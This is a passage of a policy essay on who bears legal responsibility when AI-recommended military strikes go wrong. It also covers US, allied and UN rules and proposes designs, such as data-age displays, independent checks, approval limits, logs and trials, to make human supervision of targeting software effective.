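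A commander with live positions, drone video and a log of every message may also find it harder to argue that distance limited his ability to investigate his troops. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. They found that the trial judges had not properly considered the limits he faced, as a remote commander, in investigating troops abroad.

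More information could raise the standard that officers are held to. *The law of targeting's mechanisation and objectivisation* notes that the "reasonable commander" test leaves officers considerable discretion, and argues that the law itself is changing as armies adopt AI. If a headquarters can check a building's current use in two minutes, approving a strike without that check looks less reasonable than it did ten years ago. A cautious officer may therefore prefer not to have the information. Many legal systems treat deliberate ignorance much like knowledge, so an officer who switched off a map layer to avoid knowing what it showed would have a poor defence if a prosecutor could prove that motive.

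### Acting on an ally's recommendation

A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes an officer who has to judge a target chosen by a partner country's AI model. The recommendation arrives at 2.47 in the morning with a confidence of 0.94. A partner intelligence cell whose members he has never met has watched the target for sixteen hours. He has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for his legal adviser. He asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?"

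The article argues that published Australian doctrine doesn't specify who is accountable. A March 2026 Defence policy requires AI to comply with the law and certain values, but doesn't specify what an officer must do before approving an AI recommendation. Australia's partners word their standards differently. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO refers to judgement, care and clear human responsibility. In practice, according to the article, Australian officers work to whichever standard the partner has built into the tool.

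This is one officer's argument, not official doctrine, and the gap it describes is more in procedure than in law. The officer making the decision already has to distinguish civilians from fighters, weigh the expected harm and take feasible precautions. He lacks a settled way to do this in ninety seconds with evidence he can't inspect. The article suggests that his legal adviser first check whether the target is lawful on the evidence that Australia holds, "independent of the AI". If Australia holds no such evidence, the officer is relying on the ally's word and can't change that in ninety seconds.

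Australians and Americans also face different legal risks, because Australia has joined the ICC and Additional Protocol I and the United States has joined neither. An Australian who approves an American recommendation could therefore be prosecuted at the ICC, which would have more difficulty prosecuting the American analyst who prepared it. The article ends with a true reminder that its readers can say no, but it doesn't explain when they should.

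### One strike, five people

Imagine an Australian major approves a strike on what appears to be a row of rocket launchers in a yard. They turn out to be buses, and 14 people die.

In the company's tests, 12 of every 100 vehicles in towns that the model labelled launchers were something else. The developer's manual gave only the overall figure of 4 in 100. Five weeks before the strike, a data analyst in the ally's intelligence cell received a note that the city had moved its bus depot to the yard, but the note was still in a queue of 400 when the strike happened. An Australian sergeant operating the system thought the vehicles looked odd, but he had 40 seconds to decide and the target had a score of 0.94, so he passed it on without comment. The major didn't notice the small transport symbol beside the yard on his map. The allied government had supplied the software and the recommendation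 without passing on the test results for towns.

| Person or body | Most likely consequence | Fact that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | None under the law of war; perhaps a dispute over the contract | She hid the results for towns because she wanted the strikes to go ahead regardless |
| Data analyst | A reprimand, if he broke a rule on urgent notes | He read the note and sent the old entry anyway |
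| Operator | A reprimand or retraining | He recognised the buses and said nothing |
| Approving officer | An investigation into whether he took feasible precautions | He saw the symbol and approved the strike anyway |
| Allied government | Political pressure, perhaps a share of the compensation | It knew that the recommendation was false when it sent it |

Scharf and Bazzy would extend command responsibility to developers, as people who in effect command part of the system. Civilian superiors are liable only for subordinates under their "effective authority and control", and only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, according to Article 28 of the Rome Statute, reproduced in CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*. The developer here doesn't fit well, because she couldn't give the sergeant an order or stop the strike.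 Prosecuting her for assisting a crime would be no easier, because the statute requires that she acted for the purpose of facilitating it.

The developer is also harder to hold accountable because errors made in training a model can come years before anyone dies. Laurie Blank of Emory University calls this "temporal accountability collapse," according to Responsible Statecraft. By the time of a death, the developer may have changed jobs and her company may have replaced the model. American law also shields contractors from many lawsuits over equipment that met the government's specifications. The manual is the strongest evidence against her company, because it is easier to prove that the company left out a known weakness than that the training data was flawed.

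The major has the clearest legal duty because he decided on the attack. He may answer that he had ninety seconds, a high score and no warning from anyone below him. Whether that excuses him depends largely on the target. If launchers were about to fire, much of his haste would be excusable, but if the vehicles had stood in the yard for a week, he could have asked for another look. The sergeant is the most likely to be blamed for the system's failures as well as his own. He was wrong to stay silent, but he knew less than the developer or the analyst and had no easy way to record a doubt in the system.

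Australia remains responsible for the attack by its own forces even if all five avoid prosecution. The families' best hope is probably compensation from the Australian government, which could then try to recover some of the money from its ally.

Each of the five could have prevented the deaths with one ordinary act, such as printing a figure, reading a note or voicing a doubt, whereas in Sparrow's gap nobody controls the machine. Each could also assume that someone else would catch the mistake. A good investigation would divide the blame according to what each person knew and could have done. It would also look beyond the five to the commander who allowed ninety seconds for the decision and the manager who let 400 notes pile up.

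## Which rules and designs would make human supervision effective?

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons requires human judgement over the use of force, but it sets no minimum time for checking a target and no maximum age for the data behind it. A headquarters could give an officer ninety seconds per strike, leave 400 notes unread and still comply. Fairly simple designs could address these gaps. For example, the screen could show the date when someone last confirmed a building's use. Hardly any of these designs have had a public trial in targeting, so the case for them relies mostly on past accidents, arithmetic and experience in other fields.

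### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats have defended this in UN talks by arguing that no single level suits every weapon. They have a point, because a ship's gun may have seconds to stop a missile while a bomber crew attacking a bridge may have hours. But so broad a term doesn't help an officer decide whether 20 seconds is enough.

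The directive is more specific about the weapons themselves. It requires them to work as intended, operate within a limited area and let people end an attack, according to a summary by Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind the aircraft-recognition experiment, oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. He told Breaking Defense that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon system and doesn't cover early research or field experiments.

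Even officers have misread the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required a human to authorise an engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that he was wrong. In 2026 a defence official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe practice, but the directive sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that need no such operator. According to Just Security, the US military already has some weapons that could act fully autonomously and fields them as semi-autonomous only because of policy. An order could remove human approval for those weapons without any change to the hardware.

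The larger gap is that software that only recommends targets can escape a review that a much simpler drone would have to pass. Unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities can escape it too. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists them among the exclusions from the Pentagon directive. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system.

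That would close the gap, but a full senior review of every database and language model in the chain would be slow, and companies may update some of them every few weeks. A narrower rule could require review only for software that routinely determines which people or buildings an officer considers for attack, with a shorter review for updates. The Pentagon would have to review Maven's ranking of targets but not its fuel calculator.

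Outsiders also can't tell how well the existing reviews work. In October 2023 Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon can reasonably keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, but it could still publish how many weapons it reviewed, rejected or sent back for changes each year without naming any.

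### The doctrine and the order of 2026

The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it, and most public knowledge of it comes from a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. A new chapter describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and adds that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

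The same document warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix states that automation doesn't replace human thinking. It keeps commanders responsible for priorities, timing and obedience to the law of war, whatever tool they use. It also adds material on reducing harm to civilians, which a Joint Staff spokesperson called a key update. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them.

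The doctrine's chapter about the future shows which way planners expect to go, but it doesn't order a change to current practice, so it isn't evidence that American forces have stopped requiring human approval. If the planners are right, the guidelines need to exist before the systems arrive, because an army that has trained and staffed itself around a fast process will find it hard to slow down.

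On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. Gallego worried that a hurried revision could shorten testing or restrict commanders' ability to use their judgement. Horowitz was less worried, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons and that the directive's 2023 text could already accommodate new technology.

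There was no public sign of the new directive in early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the text without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Meanwhile, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a four-star headquarters for unmanned forces to start work by October 2027. The planners wrote that if Congress doesn't pass legislation for it, the defence secretary can delegate the authority he already has.

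### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would turn much of the directive into law and add detail. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists the main requirements. People would have to be able to supervise a system and stop it, and controllers would have to receive enough data to monitor it. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. The bill would forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

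Another provision would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. This appears to cover software like Maven, which the directive may not. But the bill repeats the directive's vague phrase without specifying what that judgement should involve, so an officer who clicks "accept" 200 times an hour might still comply.

The House bill is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, telling it to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, made a case for such flexibility, telling NOTUS that new inventions could make an AI policy outdated within six months. His argument applies better to technical standards than to basic duties. For example, a new AI model wouldn't make a requirement to record what the officer saw obsolete.

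Neither version had become law by early December 2026. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). On 14 July, the Senate had failed to get enough votes to begin debate on its own bill. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still described the defence bill as pending on 1 December. Both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027. Jack Reed, a Democrat whose proposal supplied much of the Senate text, would then be in line to chair the committee that would start work on a new bill.

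### The dispute with AI suppliers

While Congress debated legal limits, the Pentagon tried to remove the limits in its suppliers' contracts. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and an American appeals court has upheld that decision, according to a headline carried by C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

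The Pentagon can reasonably argue that an elected government, not a software company, should decide how its forces fight. A commander also needs to know before a battle that a supplier won't withdraw a tool over a disagreement. But "lawful" is a loose limit when no American statute bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said the models weren't yet reliable enough for such weapons, and a supplier may know about failures its customer hasn't discovered.

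Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons wouldn't have settled how to supervise Maven, because a system that proposes 1,000 targets for officers to approve is not fully autonomous, however little time the officers get. A more useful contract would require the supplier to disclose test results for the places and tasks in which the military plans to use the system, and to warn the military when an update changes those results.

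### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

American allies use similar language. Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under NATO's 2021 principles, people should be able to trace how an AI system reached its output, detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. These principles give buyers a useful checklist, but like the American phrase, they don't set a number that an inspector could check.

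UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and has asked governments to agree on a treaty by the end of 2026. Campaigners want any treaty to require "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch called the 2023 American directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The choice between "judgment" and "control" matters because an officer could exercise judgment in launching a weapon but be unable to stop it afterwards. Even a treaty that requires control could leave out targeting software that waits for a person to click, much as the directive does, because the UN talks have centred on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

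### Which designs would have helped?

The table applies four designs to the known cases. The entries are judgements based on published accounts, not test results, and those for Lavender follow the Israeli officers' account. The table leaves out logs and trials because they mainly help to prevent future mistakes.

| Design | Vincennes, 1988 | Kabul, 2021 | Lavender, from 2023 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
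| Age and uncertainty on the screen | Probably, if it showed that the aircraft was climbing | Little, because the video was live | Some, against old locations | Probably |
| Independent second check | Perhaps, but there were under four minutes | Probably | Probably, if it covered more than the target's sex | Probably |
| Limit on approvals per hour | No | No | Yes, against 20-second checks | Perhaps |
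| Limits set in advance | Perhaps | Perhaps, if seeing a child cancelled the launch | Only if stricter than the reported ones | Yes, if they excluded buildings with no recent confirmation |

These cases all ended badly, so they show what a design might have prevented but not which correct strikes it would have delayed or stopped. A commander comparing designs needs to know both, and only a trial can show the effect on correct strikes.

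### Showing how old and uncertain the data is

The cheapest change is to show an officer when someone last confirmed what a building is used for, separately from the date of its latest photograph. Suppose that 2 per cent of buildings change their use each year. The share that has changed after eight years is:

1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15 per cent

In a list of 1,000 buildings that nobody has checked for eight years, about 150 would then have a new use, though not always a civilian one. The real rate varies by place, and a war can raise it quickly if families move into empty barracks. The officer can still learn more from a rough estimate than from a sharp new photograph with an old label.

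The display takes a second or two to read. If the software also holds back any building without a recent confirmation, the check becomes more effective but slower. If 300 of 1,000 planned targets failed this rule and an analyst needed 20 minutes for each, that would add 100 hours of work, plus any wait for new images. This is feasible before a planned campaign. For a rocket launcher about to fire, the rule would need to limit the confirmation's age to minutes.

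Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. This check takes seconds and could have helped in Minab if the map had shown the school. But public maps omit many buildings, and an enemy could add a false clinic to one. The software should therefore treat a mismatch as a reason to look again, and never treat the lack of one as proof that a building is military.

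Warnings can also make people careless. Some of Central Command's staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale information, but it was not doing so. A screen should therefore distinguish "checked, no conflict found" from "not checked", because a blank space could mean either. If the software attached a warning to 800 of 1,000 entries, officers would soon stop reading the warnings. Designers could reserve prominent warnings for cases where an error would do the most harm, such as a large building beside a residential street.

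An officer can do more with "in towns, 12 of 100 such labels were wrong" than with a confidence score of 0.94, provided the figure comes from recent tests in towns. If nobody has tested the software in towns, the screen should show that instead of an error rate measured in the desert.

### A second check that is really separate

A second reviewer should see the photograph before the software's label and shouldn't know what the first reviewer decided, so that he doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. He also needs at least one source that wasn't used for the original entry. The new targeting doctrine suggests that AI could compare data from several platforms to confirm information, which works only if the platforms' evidence is independent.

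The benefit falls quickly as the mistakes overlap. In the earlier illustration, a fully independent second reviewer raised the share of approved targets that were right from 46 to 80 per cent. Now suppose that half of the 99 false flags that the first reviewer let through would fool anyone who relied on the same source, and that the second reviewer passes 20 per cent of the rest, while the number of correct flags they approve stays at 81.2:

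false flags approved = 99 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 59

share right = 81.2 / (81.2 + 59.4) ≈ 58 per cent

The headquarters still employs two reviewers but has lost most of the benefit of having two. Giving the second reviewer a new image would help more than telling him to concentrate harder.

Evidence from hospitals gives reason for caution about having two people review each target. Nurses in many countries have to check certain drugs in pairs, but a 2020 review by Alain Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence that this reduced errors compared with a single check. One plausible reason is that the second nurse often watches the first instead of checking independently. Target reviewers could do the same, particularly if the first reviewer outranks the second.

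A check by a second person need not add much delay if both people work at once, but it doubles the staff. If they need another drone flight, it may add hours. After the Kabul strike, the Air Force inspector general proposed a less demanding check, in which one person in the room has the job of arguing against the prevailing view. That person must be able to stop the strike, or at least send it to someone more senior, because otherwise a tired team can hear the objection and carry on.

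### A limit on approvals per hour

A limit on how many targets each officer can approve per hour would reveal when there are too few officers to check every target properly. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the software could accept at most six approvals an hour from each officer. Checking 500 targets a day, the upper end of the reported American pace in Iran, would then take about 83 hours of work, or seven officers on twelve-hour shifts. If the limit also covered the 5,000 nominations that Maven could process in a day, about 70 officers would be needed.

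Seven officers is a small number for a campaign of that size, so a shortage of officers can't justify checking each planned target for only a few seconds, though a shortage of drones or analysts still might. A commander who wanted to strike 1,000 targets on the first day would have to assign 14 officers, start the reviews earlier or override the limit in his own name.

Medicine offers a close parallel in American regulations that let a laboratory worker screen at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, or almost five minutes a slide. Like people supervising AI-assisted targeting, these workers look for rare dangerous cases among many harmless ones, and regulators didn't trust laboratories to resist the pressure to hurry. This supports having a limit in targeting but doesn't show what it should be. No public experiment seems to have tested such a limit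 with military staff.

People could also evade the limit. An officer could approve a target after three seconds, then wait for the timer to release the next one. A headquarters could put 50 buildings into one "target" and approve them together, so the limit would have to count buildings. Enemy attacks create a more serious problem, because an officer defending a base against 30 drones can't stop after six. A sensible rule would exempt immediate defence, but define it narrowly and require staff to record each use, because staff under pressure will be tempted to describe ordinary targets as urgent.

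### Limits set in advance by the commander

When there is no time to approve each shot, a person can still decide beforehand which shots the machine may take. The US Navy has done this for decades with Aegis, the combat system that the Vincennes carried. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how crews write "doctrine" into the system, meaning a set of conditions such as a track's speed, height, heading and distance from the ship. In the most automatic setting, Aegis fires at any track that meets the conditions unless a sailor stops it. In slower settings, a person has to act before the ship fires, and a physical switch can block firing altogether.

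The captain does most of his thinking before the attack, when he can ask which civilian aircraft might meet the same conditions. This design is the fastest in combat because it takes up time only during preparation. It also suits the open sea, where few objects approach a warship at missile speed by accident. Public data doesn't show how often crews have used the most automatic setting in battle, so a long history without a well-known disaster is only modest evidence that the setting is safe.

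Limits set in advance can fail if their conditions are too broad, as the Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was in 2003. Each limit therefore needs an expiry date and a new review for each theatre.

Commanders could use the same method for recommendations. Before the first nomination, a commander might order the software to hold back any building without a confirmed use in the past 90 days and any target within 200 metres of a known school. For a strike on a car, the commander could allow a launch only if someone confirmed in the last 30 seconds that no child was in view. Under that rule, the watcher's silence in Kabul would have stopped the missile.

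In a 2023 chapter called *Meaningful Human Command*, the Australian philosopher Kate Devitt extends this idea with an "advance control directive". She models it on the medical directives in which patients state which treatments they want if they later can't speak for themselves. A commander would work out in advance, slowly and carefully, what an autonomous system may do in situations that develop too fast for him or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive. By signing the directive, he would accept responsibility for those actions.

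The proposal is conceptual, and its medical comparison has two weaknesses. A patient consents to risks to her own body, while a commander accepts risks on behalf of strangers. Patients also often write directives that don't anticipate the illness they eventually have, and an enemy will deliberately create situations the commander didn't foresee. Advance limits are therefore most convincing as prohibitions. A ban on striking anything within 200 metres of a school stays fairly safe in an unforeseen situation, but an instruction to strike anything that looks like a launcher does not.

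Even a well-designed limit enforces the commander's values, whatever they are. The Israeli army, for example, reportedly set limits in advance on how many bystander deaths it would permit.

### Records of what the officer saw and refused

A useful log stores the screen as it was when the officer decided, including the label, the score, the age of the data and the software version. It should also record which photographs he opened and which targets he rejected. Without the rejections, investigators can't distinguish an officer who approved 40 good targets from one who approved everything he was shown. The Senate bill's requirement to keep "target selection data and logic" covers part of this. The data is easy to store, but the logic is harder because an image classifier produces scores without reasons, and a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

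Automatic recording takes none of the officer's time, but giving a ten-second reason for each of 1,500 decisions a day would take about four hours of staff time. The system should require reasons for approvals as well as refusals, since an officer who has to explain only his refusals will refuse less.

Logs become much more useful when someone compares them with what the weapons hit. If American forces had audited 5 per cent of 300 strikes a day, they would have examined 450 in a month. If 5 per cent of the strikes were wrong, the auditors would have found about 22 mistakes and could have estimated the error rate to within about two percentage points. At two hours per strike, the audits would have taken 30 hours of work a day, or four people on eight-hour shifts. Officers would also have learned which of their own approvals were wrong, something they seldom find out otherwise.

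The Senate has proposed collecting reports of near misses, which could add cases in which someone caught the error in time. The aviation industry has learned a great deal from such reports, partly because American pilots who file them can avoid some penalties. Soldiers would need similar protection, or they would report only mistakes others had already noticed.

The main objection to relying on logs is that a log doesn't stop anything by itself, and the military usually controls it. Congress could give independent inspectors access to the original logs. An officer who knows that the software counts the photographs he opens may open them without looking, so the army would also have to test whether he can still spot a bad target.

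### Trials of people and software together

A trial with planted mistakes would show whether any of these designs improves decisions, and it need not be huge. Suppose reviewers catch 80 per cent of mistakes on the current screen and designers hope that a new one will raise this to 90 per cent. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement), each screen needs about this many planted mistakes:

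n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

The mistakes have to be rare, because frequent ones would keep the reviewers unusually alert. With one mistake in every 50 nominations, the trial would need about 9,800 nominations per screen. At ten minutes each, 20 reviewers would need roughly two working weeks to check them. A careful trial would use more people, because one inattentive reviewer would miss many mistakes and distort the result. It would still cost very little compared with a defence budget of more than a trillion dollars.

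Airports already do something similar during ordinary work. Many X-ray machines occasionally add a fake weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many threats they miss. Doing this during live targeting would be dangerous, because a planted building that staff failed to catch could end up on a real strike list. The military could instead keep the planted cases on a separate training system, where staff would spend an hour each week. This would measure skill less realistically but couldn't cause a real strike.

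Trials can delay a new tool by weeks, and Pentagon leaders worry that China won't wait. The delay is hard to defend if the old tool is clearly worse and soldiers need a replacement at once. For most updates, though, the army can keep using the current version while it tests the next. A more awkward problem is that trial results go out of date, because a new model, a new theatre or an enemy's decoys can change how often people and software fail. The army would have to run a short version of the trial after each large change and monitor the error rate between trials.

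The Senate bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for showing that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Liang reports that the Pentagon's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. If Congress approved both, the office would have to do its most difficult testing after that cut.

Monitoring after fielding also looks weak. GAO, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which help identify targets. Officials on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once troops had it, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, which encourage such monitoring.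 Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But the division that teaches staff about these principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the others.
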